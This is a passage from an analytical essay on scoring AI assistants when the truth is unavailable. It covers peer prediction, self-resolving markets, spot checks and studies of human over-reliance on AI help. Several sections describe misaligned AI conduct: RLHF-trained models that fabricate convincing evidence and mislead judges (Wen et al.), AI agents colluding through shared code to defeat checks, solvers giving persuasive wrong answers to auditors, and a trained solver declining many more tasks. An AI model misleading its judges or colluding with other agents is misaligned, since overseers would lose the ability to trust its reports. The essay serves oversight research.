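The 80% example shows how large that second effect can be. A reviewer with a high impression believes that the plan is 80% likely to be promising. Suppose the designer has no access to the truth and instead scores this reviewer against the honest probability stated by one other person, who has formed an independent impression. The other person has a 68% chance of saying 80% and a 32% chance of saying 20%, which averages to 61%, so the reviewer expects the best score from reporting 61%. The distortion shrinks as the other person becomes better informed. If that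 person has five independent impressions, the reviewer's best report rises to 74%, and with ten it rises to 78%.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, build a market on this idea. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, the market stops with a fixed probability. The last forecast, r, then takes the place of the true answer. A participant who moved the forecast from q to q′ earns

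r ln(q′/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q′)/(1 − q)).

This is a logarithmic market scoring rule that treats the answer as "yes" with probability r. Someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 80% earns 0.33 if the market ends at 90%, and loses 0.50 if it ends at 30%.

The self-resolving market stops at random, so nobody knows whether they are the last to report. This solves a problem that Miller and colleagues had noticed when people report in sequence. If everyone knows who will report last, that person has no reason to be honest. The person before them then has no honest report to predict, and everyone earlier in the sequence can lose their reason to be honest in the same way.

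The last few participants need separate treatment because the final forecaster may believe what they say. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market stands at 50%. The first participant's evidence will justify either 49% or 99%, and the next participant has almost no evidence. If the evidence justifies 49%, an honest report scores −0.693 and a claim of 99% scores −0.055, before the earlier forecast's score is subtracted. The false claim scores better because the next participant believes and repeats it, and two confident forecasts that agree score better than two uncertain ones.

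The solution is to pay the last k participants a flat fee, so that at least k people with their own evidence make forecasts between any scored forecast and the end. A false claim then works only if it still has an effect after those people have added their evidence. In the 80% example, each extra impression lowers the upper limit on the possible distortion by 20%, and the paper's formula requires k to be at least 6. If the market stops with a probability of 4% after each forecast, it has 25 participants on average, and with k = 6 each has a 22% chance of receiving only the flat fee. A sponsor who has k trusted people could place them at the end instead.

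Under these rules, it is a strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium for everyone to be honest and to believe that the others are. The proof assumes that

- participants are rational, care only about their average payment and know this about one another;
- they start from the same background beliefs;
- different evidence always leads to different forecasts, so that later participants can work out from a forecast what its author knew;
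- their evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed; and
- everyone has at least some minimum amount of evidence, but no single piece is close to conclusive.

The third assumption excludes the XOR example, where neither bit changes the forecast on its own. The fourth rules out contributors who rely on the same source, which could be a serious restriction for AI assistants built from the same model.

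Bayesian Investor's blog post *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024) questions whether anything ties such a market's forecasts to the truth. The theory relies on honest traders, which the post calls reasonable if there is even a small chance that the truth will come out and settle the market, but less so if everyone knows that only the last forecast will count. The post also estimates that if M of N traders want to push the result in one direction, the chance that they distort the final rewards is M/N, or 12% for 3 traders out of 25. The real risk may be higher, since these traders can still mislead an honest last trader with their earlier forecasts.

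The criticism seems right but limited. The proof shows that nobody gains by being the only dishonest participant, but it does not explain why participants would expect others to be honest. The market also has equilibria where forecasts carry no information, though these pay almost everyone nothing.

Bayesian Investor still expects self-resolving markets to be useful for some questions, such as whether a social media site in spring 2020 should have treated claims of a laboratory origin for Covid-19 as misinformation. The evidence has improved since then without settling the matter, so people in 2020 would have had good reason to predict what better-informed people would say later. But a market on how many angels can fit on the head of a pin would be pointless, because traders have no reason to expect that later traders will know more.

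### Shared information and truth

Peer prediction rewards information that a report shares with other people's reports. How much the reward indicates about accuracy depends on where the reports come from. In the next table, half of all plans are promising, and both reviewers are honest in every row. The peer score is the first reviewer's average score as a source. The accuracy gain is the average amount that the first reviewer's report would add to the logarithmic score of a Bayesian judge who starts at 50%.

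| What the reviewers rely on | Peer score | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests, each right 80% of the time | 0.066 | 0.193 |
| The same test, right 80% of the time | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| How polished the plan looks, which is unrelated to its quality | 0.693 | 0 |
| The first has a conclusive test, the second goes by polish | 0 | 0.693 |

In the top row, the reviewers have nothing in common except the truth, so any information they share must be about the truth. The average peer score can then never exceed the accuracy gain, and a high peer score is good evidence that a report is informative. In the other rows, peer scores don't reflect how useful the reports are. Two reviewers who share a test score ten times as high for reports that are no more useful. Two who share a superficial impression get the maximum score for reports that are useless to the judge, while a reviewer who alone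 knows the answer scores zero.

Lying does not explain any of these differences, so better incentives for honesty would not remove them. Robertson and Koyejo (2025) explain in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* what such scores guarantee. By the data processing inequality, a contributor who only distorts or withholds their own evidence cannot increase its mutual information with someone else's report. The result does not cover a contributor who looks for different evidence. Robertson and Koyejo warn that a higher score may not mean better quality when contributors add "shared but unhelpful overlap", and they treat the score mainly as a sign that information has been preserved.

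The original theory did not need to distinguish shared opinion from truth. Miller and colleagues suggest defining a product's type by the share of people who rate it highly, so 70% of users like a product of type 7. For a restaurant or a film, that share is roughly what readers of reviews want to know. But a research plan can impress 70% of reviewers and still rest on a mistake that none of them noticed.

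Peer prediction can also fail to reward specialist detail. Lehmann gives the example of a person who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph but expects others to see only a lynx. Rewarding matching answers leads this person to write "lynx". The source, target and expert design removes the penalty for being specific, because an expert who reads "Iberian lynx" can still predict that the target will write "lynx". But the extra detail increases the reward only if it helps to predict someone else's answer. Recruiting other specialists as peers would help, as long as they don't all miss the same things.

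### Scoring against other assistants or against the judge

When developers can't score an AI assistant against the truth, they can score it against other assistants' reports or against what the judge later reports believing.

When the score comes from other assistants that have not seen the message, persuading the judge does not raise it. An assistant that tells the judge that a broken program works will lose points if independent assistants have found the bug. However, the score then measures what the assistant reports, not what the judge learns from it, so an assistant could get full marks for a correct answer that teaches the judge nothing. Making the judge the expert in Schoenebeck and Yu's design would partly fix this, since the assistant, as the source, would then be scored on how much it improves the judge's predictions. But the judge would be predicting another assistant's answer,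 so the assistant could still be rewarded for an error that the two assistants share.

Developers can score the assistant against the judge's own later belief, using the formula from the self-resolving market with r as that belief. The score depends heavily on what the judge learns before the developers measure r. If they measure it immediately after the assistant's message, any message that changes the judge's mind earns a positive score. In the opening example, the walk-through of the faulty program moved the reviewer from 60% to 90%. If the reviewer learns nothing more, r is 90% and the assistant earns 0.23. If the reviewer later sees the failing input and drops to 10%, the assistant loses 1.21, close to the 1.39 it would lose against the true answer.

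Scoring is also harder when the assistant knows the judge well. Miller and colleagues discuss an economic model of "yes men", in which employees report what they think the boss will say. If an employee has both their own evidence and a clue to the boss's opinion, no scoring formula can get them to report only the evidence. A model trained on a judge's reactions could pick up many such clues. It would then score higher by anticipating the judge's settled prejudices than by challenging them, unless its evidence was strong enough to change the judge's mind permanently.

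Both problems shrink if developers take the later belief from a judge who has also read evidence from several other assistants, as in the self-resolving market. That evidence has to come from different sources, because if the other assistants repeat the same mistake, the later judge will be just as wrong and more confident, and every assistant that made the mistake will earn a reward for it.

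## The theory of collusion and spot checks

In the 80% example, two reviewers who say "high" about every plan each score −0.39 under the original peer prediction formula, compared with −0.63 for two honest reviewers. If one of the colluding reviewers goes back to honest reports while the other keeps saying "high", the honest one's score drops to −0.76. This is an uninformative equilibrium because the reports carry no information and neither reviewer gains by changing alone.

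The reviewers also save the effort of reading. At $74 per point, the rate that just covered a $10 reading cost, two reviewers who always say "high" end up about $28 per plan better off than two honest ones. Paying more per point gives a reviewer more reason to be honest when the other reviewer is honest, but it also widens this gap.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, note that every peer prediction method has uninformative equilibria. If nobody else's report depends on the plan, reading it can't help anyone match those reports. So, as with self-resolving markets, a proof that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't show that people will start out honest.

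### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

Many later designs leave bad equilibria in place but aim to make honesty pay better than any of them. Correlated agreement, which penalizes agreement across different plans, pays honest reviewers 0.18 and pays nothing to two reviewers who always say "high". But always saying "high" is still stable, because a reviewer with such a partner can't earn more than 0 on average, whatever they report, and reading costs money. The designer has to hope that the participants will find the better-paid equilibrium.

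Colluders can also swap the labels, calling every plan that impresses them "low" and every other plan "high". If both reviewers in the 80% example do this, each earns the same as if both had been honest. A reviewer with a high impression now expects a 68% chance that the other will say "low", just as an honest reviewer with a low impression does. So if a payment rule uses only the reports and makes honesty stable, it also makes the swap stable. A few trusted evaluations would expose the swap, because honest reports match the truth 80% of the time and swapped reports match it 20% of the time.

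When the two answers are not symmetric, payments can sometimes prevent the swap. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) gives the example of a plumber who has an 80% chance of being good. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of their clients and bad ones 15%. Four clients report on the same plumber, and the designer wants an honest report to earn at least $1 more on average than a lie when the other clients are honest.

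The cheapest way to achieve this is to pay only when all four agree, $1.55 for "good" and $3.27 for "bad". The collusion-resistant scheme instead pays a client when exactly two of the other three agree with them, $6.29 for "good" and $12.37 for "bad". It adds a token amount for contradicting three unanimous reports. These are the average payments per client that their formulas give:

| What all four clients do | Pay for unanimity | Pay when all but one agree |
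|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | $1.15 | $1.82 |
| Always say "good" | $1.55 | $0 |
| Always say "bad" | $3.27 | $0 |
| Swap the labels | $1.88 | $2.55 |

Under the unanimity scheme, always saying "good" and always saying "bad" are both stable, and both beat honesty. Honesty is the only one of the four strategies that is stable under the collusion-resistant scheme. That scheme is based on the idea that perfect agreement is suspicious, because real plumbers occasionally disappoint someone.

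However, the swap is only barely unstable. If the others swap, a client who received bad work gains no more than a fraction of the token amount by reporting it truthfully. If the clients could commit to the swap, each would earn 40% more than by being honest. Jurca and Faltings state their result for any set of probabilities, but it cannot hold in the symmetric 80% example, where the swap is always stable.

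What payments can achieve also depends on how the colluders coordinate:

- If they talk after seeing their evidence, no payment can strictly reward the truth. A client who already knows the other reports faces the same payments whatever work they received.
- If they agree in advance that some will always say "good" and others always "bad", at least one false equilibrium always survives. The designer can still make it worse for some of the colluders than honesty.
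- If more than half of the participants collude, no payment can make honesty each colluder's best policy whatever the other colluders do. With up to half colluding, it usually can. In simulations of 5,000 random problems, protection was nearly free until about a third of the participants colluded, and its cost then rose exponentially.
- If one person controls all the reports but one, a single honest report is enough in theory, but the payments can be very large. If that person controls every report, nothing works.

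These schemes all require the designer to know the underlying probabilities and roughly how many participants might collude. They also need at least four reports, because with fewer they cannot pay for near-agreement on both answers while paying nothing for unanimity.

AI systems may be harder to keep from colluding than a plumber's clients. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that AI agents might share code or written reasoning, which would let them make credible commitments to one another, as the clients in the swap could not. Copies of one model may also act like a single person with many accounts, especially if developers train them on their combined reward.

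### Agreement on cheap signals

Reviewers can stop being informative without coordinating. They can all judge by polish, which anyone can see at a glance but is unrelated to quality. If half of the plans look polished, correlated agreement gives each of these reviewers 0.5, almost three times what honest readers get. The penalty for agreement across plans doesn't prevent this, because polish varies from plan to plan just as quality does. Under determinant mutual information with four questions, they get 0.25 and honest readers get 0.032.

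The low-effort signal could equally be length, a confident tone or a prejudice that all the reviewers share. Reviewers don't have to agree on it very reliably. Suppose a point is worth $100 and reading a plan costs $10, so that honest readers keep $8 per plan under correlated agreement. If two people's first impressions match only 60% of the time, reporting those impressions earns $10 per plan.

Gao and colleagues prove that a peer prediction method that works without knowing how participants' evidence is distributed cannot rule out collusion on an irrelevant signal. Suppose the method can get people to honestly report evidence with a particular distribution, and participants have two separate signals with that distribution. One describes quality and takes effort to obtain, while the other is free and irrelevant. The method pays the same for both, so everyone is better off reporting the free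 one. Some methods are guaranteed to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, or even the best policy whatever others do, but these guarantees assume that each person has only one signal to report.

One possible repair relies on careful reviewers usually being able to see the low-effort signal too. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a design by Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck that pays careful participants for correctly predicting what careless ones will report. This could help when expertise forms a clear hierarchy, but not when the careful reviewers share the prejudice without noticing it.

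### The arithmetic of spot checks

A spot check is a costly, trusted evaluation of a randomly chosen fraction of the questions. Its deterrent effect follows from one inequality. If a participant gains g by cheating, the sponsor checks a fraction p of the reports, and a report that fails a check earns G less than one that passes, then cheating doesn't pay when

p × G × d > g,

where d is how much more likely an honest report is to pass than a dishonest one.

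If checks never make mistakes, d is 1, and deterring a $10 gain takes a penalty above $20 at a 50% checking rate, $200 at 5% and $1,000 at 1%. In the 80% example, a reviewer who reads the plan matches the truth 80% of the time and one who guesses does so 50% of the time, so d is only 0.3. At a 5% checking rate, the penalty must exceed $667. Careful reviewers will sometimes be penalized too, because one in five of their reports is wrong.

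The sponsor can penalize a reviewer by withholding a bonus instead of charging a fine. With the smallest sufficient bonus, the sponsor pays an honest reviewer about $27 per plan on average, however rarely it checks, but rarer checks make the payments larger and less frequent. With a 33% checking rate and a $100 bonus, the standard deviation of the payment per plan is $44. With a 1% rate and a $3,333 bonus, it is $297. People may dislike that much risk, and a teacher who rewards students with grades cannot offer a bonus of that size. Developers can give a model in training any reward they like, but rare, large rewards make the training signal noisier.

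Spot checks also make the accuracy gain usable when resolving every question would cost too much. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule keeps its incentives even if each forecast has only some chance of being scored. For example, researchers could score forecasts of whether ten studies will replicate even if they can afford to repeat only one. Developers could likewise reward an assistant with the accuracy gain on a random 5% of questions and give it nothing on the rest. This works only if the assistant can't tell in advance which questions will be checked, and it doesn't help with questions that no trusted evaluator could answer.

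### Does peer prediction reduce the checking needed?

The two methods can be combined by checking some reports and using peer prediction for the others. Gao and colleagues compare this hybrid with a simpler scheme that pays a constant amount for every unchecked report. They prove that when participants can all observe the same irrelevant signal without effort, the simpler scheme never needs more checks than the hybrid. It also offers a stronger guarantee, because each person's pay doesn't depend on what the others do.

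Suppose again that reading costs $10 and a point is worth $100. On a checked plan, the sponsor scores a report by its agreement with the true answer, minus its agreement with the true answer to an unrelated plan. Reading then earns $30 on average and reporting polish earns nothing, so if reviewers are paid only for checked plans, checking one plan in three is enough to cover the cost of reading. In the hybrid, reviewers are also paid for unchecked plans, and those who report polish earn $50 on each one, while honest readers earn $18. The checks have to make up for that $32 difference as well as the cost of reading, so the sponsor must check at least 68% of plans.

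| Situation | Checks alone | Checks plus correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cheap signal, $100 per point | 33% | 68% |
| Shared cheap signal, $1,000 per point | 3.3% | 53% |
| No cheap signal, $100 per point | 33% | 0% |

The figures for checks alone are the checking rates at which honesty becomes the best policy whatever others do. The hybrid figures are the checking rates at which everyone does at least as well in the honest equilibrium as in the uninformative one. If the sponsor assumes that everyone starts out honest, the hybrid needs no checks in any row.

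Xu and colleagues object to several of the theorem's assumptions. It fixes the size of the rewards, although a sponsor could pay more and check less. It adds up payments plan by plan, which rules out tournaments that pay people by rank and often motivate effort more cheaply. It also assumes that the uninformative equilibrium would pay better than honesty even if reading took no effort. In that case the smallest amount of checking would secure honesty by itself, so the theorem starts from a situation where peer prediction is worthless.

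The objection about reward size matters less than it seems. Larger rewards reduce the checking needed in the table, but they also increase the advantage of using spot checks alone. It matters more whether there is a signal that takes little effort to observe, because without one, peer prediction removes the need for checks entirely. Xu and colleagues accept that such signals are common. Their example is people who label a language model's answers, who can tell much more easily whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

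They also propose a measure of how well a peer prediction method motivates people, called its spot check equivalence. This is the fraction of questions that a sponsor with access to the truth would have to check to motivate people equally well. In one simulation, 50 workers labelled 50 items each, with five workers per item. At a moderately high effort level, simply rewarding agreement was equivalent to checking more than 60% of the items, and correlated agreement to checking slightly less than 50%. Determinant mutual information did badly despite its strong guarantee, because its scores were so noisy. All the methods did worse when everyone made little effort, since workers were then scored against each other's noisy labels.

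These figures probably overstate how well peer prediction would work in practice. The simulated workers always reported honestly what they saw, and when they made no effort they guessed independently of one another. So the simulation leaves out the behavior that Gao and colleagues worried about, where workers coordinate on signals that take little effort to observe.

### When the checker also needs an incentive

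If an AI system does the checking, it needs a reason to keep looking for errors. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a solver that produces answers and an auditor that can flag them for a fuller investigation. The solver gains Ω from a persuasive wrong answer and loses the difference between the rewards for good and bad behaviour if an audit catches it. The auditor earns a reward for each catch but pays for every audit and for false alarms. When neither side gains by changing its behaviour,

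- the auditor checks with probability Ω / (reward difference), and
- the solver behaves well with probability (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false alarm cost).

Suppose Ω is 1 and the reward difference is 4, and the auditor gains 2 for a catch, loses 0.5 for each audit and loses a further 1 for a false alarm. The auditor then checks 25% of the answers, and the solver behaves well half the time. Doubling the reward difference to 8 only reduces the auditor's checks to 12.5%, and the solver still behaves well half the time. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 2 to 10 instead increases good behaviour to 86%.

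Trusted reviewers other than the auditor could avoid this problem by checking a fixed share of all answers at random, including those the auditor passed. That share would not fall as the solver improved. With a reward difference of 8, reviewing more than 12.5% of answers would deter the solver even if the auditor never flagged anything. The reviewers could then use the auditor's flags to choose the most suspicious answers for extra checks, while the random sample would show what the auditor had missed or chosen to ignore.

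Agarwal and colleagues also tried adjusting the rewards during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model as both solver and auditor, where the auditor tried to write a test the solver's program would fail. A controller switched between eight sets of rewards depending on how well the pair had been doing. With the controller, wrong programs fell from 62% of all samples to 29%, but they stayed around 60% under fixed rewards. On a separate benchmark, the trained solver again made fewer mistakes, but it declined many more tasks and solved fewer overall than a solver trained with a simple fixed reward. This was a single training run, and the developers could test every program, so it doesn't show how well the method would work when trusted checks are rare.

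### Peer scoring with unlimited rewards

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, show how much peer scoring could achieve if rewards had no limit. Each AI agent reports its "type", meaning its abilities, its preferences, what it knows and what it believes about the other agents. The designer treats the report as a prediction of the other agents' reports, grades it with a quadratic scoring rule and multiplies the score by a constant Λ. The reward also cancels the agent's private gain from the action the designer wants, and any other action gets a reward of minus infinity. If Λ is large enough, the designer can ask for any behaviour the agents are capable of, and it is an equilibrium for them to report honestly and then obey.

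In one example, a hidden state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it is 1, both agents receive the signal H. If it is 0, one receives H and the other L. The human wants both agents to choose the action that matches the state, but each agent prefers action 1 regardless. An agent with H thinks the other has H with a probability of two thirds, and an agent with L is certain the other has H. An agent with either signal loses 2/9 of Λ on average by lying. The designer can therefore learn both signals, work out the state and get the right action every time.

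The result depends on three demanding conditions.

Different types must hold different beliefs about the other agents, and the designer must know which beliefs go with which type. The agents don't have to share background beliefs, which is an advantage over most peer prediction methods. But developers would need a reliable account of what each possible version of a model believes about the other agents.

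The closer two types' beliefs are, the larger the reward scale Λ has to be. Suppose an agent could gain up to 1 unit by lying about its type. With the beliefs in the example, a Λ of 4.5 is enough. If the two types instead put the chance that the other agent has H at 66% and 68%, Λ must be at least 1,250. Bergemann and colleagues argue that large rewards cost nothing when the agent is an AI system. They cost no money, but training cannot apply an infinite penalty, and a very large Λ would magnify any error in the designer's picture of the agents' beliefs.

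**Joint deviations.** The proof considers only one agent deviating at a time. If both agents in the example always report H, each earns 7/9 of Λ, more than the 2/3 of Λ that honesty earns on average. They then choose action 1 every time and are wrong half the time. This pact is unstable, because either agent could earn the full Λ by switching to L. But once one agent has switched, neither gains by changing its strategy. In this uninformative equilibrium, one agent always reports L and the other always reports H, and both always choose action 0 and are still wrong half the time. The agent that reports L earns more than it would by being honest, while the other earns only 1/9 of Λ.

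## Experiments on human judges with AI assistance

In theory, an approval reward can raise a model's ratings while making its judges less accurate. Wen and colleagues measured both effects by showing people the same model's output from before and after RLHF. The judges didn't know which version they were seeing, and nobody judged the same question twice.

In the programming task, ten students reviewed solutions to 250 problems. The researchers had trained the model with a reward for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This was meant to imitate human reviewers, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. In the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was right. They could consult the text, and they saw the model's choice with an argument for it. One reward model for this task was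 trained to predict people's verdicts on such arguments. A more general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' answers.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
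| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The model's own correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, judges were less accurate than a coin toss. In the programming task, the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. But those programs were harder to follow, so the students had to rely on their tests, and incorrect programs often passed them all. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

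Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions again. The models answered correctly more often, and judges' approval of wrong answers rose much less than under the original rewards. In programming, judges also became more confident and better calibrated. But in the reading task, the arguments were unconvincing and left many judges unsure, because the reward depended only on which answer the model chose. Scoring the model by the gain in judges' accuracy would also have rewarded it for getting judges to see why the answer was right.

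### A challenge to the reading results

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. It cut the texts so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. It also never gave the texts to the reward models. When a model can't find the right answer and its reward can't identify it either, training can teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

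They repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full texts, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at around 50% in the original set-up. When they shortened the texts again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their result concerns the model's accuracy, not the judges'. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be very persuasive when it is wrong. But their result undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produced the original effect.

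In a reply included in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues say that shortening inputs is common in training software, and that they withheld the texts from the reward model to imitate overseers who have no time to check long sources. The second point is partly convincing, since overseers often lack that time, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the questions couldn't read the texts either.

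The programming result holds up better. The experiment cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect. The main weakness is that there were only ten reviewers. Nine made more errors after the model was trained, and a test comparing each reviewer's two error rates gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Chandna and colleagues also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

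### Which kinds of help improve judgment

Experiments in 2022 showed that AI help can improve human judgment. In the sandwiching study by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with an unreliable model did better than the model alone or people without help. Saunders and colleagues tested written critiques, and Wen and colleagues note that the Saunders study was one of the few on assistance to include subtle, misleading errors. More recent experiments report separate results for cases where the assistant is wrong.

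*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed of these experiments, from Google DeepMind. Raters recruited online checked whether sentences from a chatbot's answers were factually accurate. Three specially trained raters per sentence provided the answer key. The assistant was a model that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the majority verdict.

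Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3%. The researchers then gave nine groups different parts of the AI's output and a tenth group no help. The table shows some of the results for those 280 sentences.

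| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing cases | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy. It is evidence of over-reliance, where the assistant's mistakes lead judges into errors they would not have made alone. Verdicts shown with a confidence figure also caused over-reliance, but a wrong verdict shown alone had no statistically clear effect. Under-reliance, where judges stay wrong although the assistant is right, appeared in every group. Even raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict misjudged 14% of the sentences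 that the AI got right.

Quoted evidence was the only form of help that produced a statistically significant improvement in overall accuracy (p = 0.023). This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers compared nine forms of help with the unaided group. If no form had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one result this strong. The evidence that judges over-relied on the fuller displays is much stronger, with p-values below 0.001.

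### Why the average can hide the harm

Judges who can't tell good advice from bad follow both. In the DeepMind study, the display with evidence, reasoning and a verdict raised accuracy by 14.7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16.5 points when the AI was wrong. If the AI is right on a share r of the questions, the average change in points is

14.7r − 16.5(1 − r).

The average gain is positive whenever r, the share of cases the AI gets right, is above 53%. At 60.5%, the gain is 2.4 points. If the same effects held on a set where the AI was right 90% of the time, the average gain would be 11.6 points, but raters would still do 16.5 points worse on the tenth it got wrong.

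Quoted evidence changed accuracy by 8.0 points when the AI was right and 2.5 when it was wrong. By the same arithmetic, the fuller display gives a higher average once the AI is right more than 74% of the time. Training on the average accuracy gain over mostly easy questions would therefore teach an assistant to give verdicts, even though verdicts do the most harm on the questions where overseers most need to notice its mistakes. An assistant with well-calibrated confidence could do better by giving a verdict only when it was sure. In a later round, Jain and colleagues varied the form of help with the AI's confidence, but this did no better than using one form throughout, probably because the AI alone still beat assisted raters on the sentences where it was confident.

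Letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leaving the rest to people worked better. Accuracy over the full set was 89.3% with majority votes from unaided raters and 91.3% when the raters saw quoted evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) explains that such combinations depend on people and AI making different errors, and on having a way to exploit the difference. Here the researchers used the AI's confidence to do this, but they chose the 62% confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they report the result.

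Neither warnings nor a bonus stopped raters from relying too much on the AI. Every assisted rater read that the AI could be wrong. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. Unaided raters then did better on the sentences the AI got wrong, but raters who saw its reasoning and verdict still relied on it too much.

In a later round, when many raters had more practice, quoted evidence also no longer made a clear difference. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than those with no help. Jain and colleagues conclude that skilled raters need different help, though the earlier benefit may also have been partly luck.

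This matters for any score that compares assisted judges with an unaided group. Raters with the full display did 2.7 points better than the earlier unaided raters but 4.1 points worse than unaided raters from the same round. An assistant scored against an old baseline would therefore get credit for what the judges had learned on their own.

### Over-reliance in other settings

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares the same 46 physicians' answers with and without help, which is closer to measuring an accuracy gain. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with help. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer 64% of the time, and those who had been right resisted its wrong answer 65% of the time.

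Citations made physicians more willing to follow the model, whether its advice was right or wrong. They adopted correct advice 77% of the time with a supporting citation and 34% without one. But they resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time with a citation, compared with 92% without one. This seems to conflict with the DeepMind result, where quoted evidence did no harm. The difference may be that DeepMind's raters saw quotations without a conclusion and had to reach their own, while the physicians saw citations supporting a recommendation the model had already made.

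The balance between help and harm varies with the task. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against a party who had not responded. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and its correct recommendations helped them more than over-reliance hurt them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Showing people its two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when its first choice was right, but made no significant difference when that choice was wrong. People who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

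Noticing an error doesn't always change a judge's verdict. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they revised their own ratings about equally often, after 21% of the planted errors and 17% of the correct ratings. A score based on whether judges agree with the assistant could therefore differ a lot from one based on their final judgments.

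The judge's confidence matters too. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, had people take a quiz while Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, chosen at random. People working alone got 70.2% right, compared with 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. If the two cases were equally common, accuracy with Claude averaged about 69%, slightly worse than working alone. But people's average confidence was 78.9% with Claude and 66.5% without it. A count of correct answers would show almost no change, while a proper scoring rule applied to people's stated probabilities would also penalise the misplaced confidence.

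### A biased assistant that still helped

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested AI assistance on questions whose answers nobody knew yet. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities for the end of December. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to follow good forecasting practice. A second group had the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had a weaker model instructed not to make forecasts.

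The table shows average errors, so lower is better. The researchers measured how far each forecast was from the true value, trimmed the extremes and divided by the spread of the control group's errors on that question.

| Question | Control | Careful assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
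| Bitcoin's hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in December | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–rouble exchange rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| **Average** | **0.89** | **0.68** | **0.64** |
| Average without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The careful assistant cut people's average forecasting error by 24% and the biased one cut it by 28%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yet when the researchers asked the assistants themselves for forecasts, the biased one was further off on all six questions. Its errors ranged from 13% to 471%, compared with 4% to 55% for the careful one.

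One explanation is that discussing numbers with a capable model helps even when its own numbers are poor, because people think harder about the question and can ignore an absurd figure. Schoenegger and colleagues favour a similar explanation. But they can't say whether either assistant was better than no AI, because the control group also had a chatbot, which they acknowledge could have made people's judgments worse.

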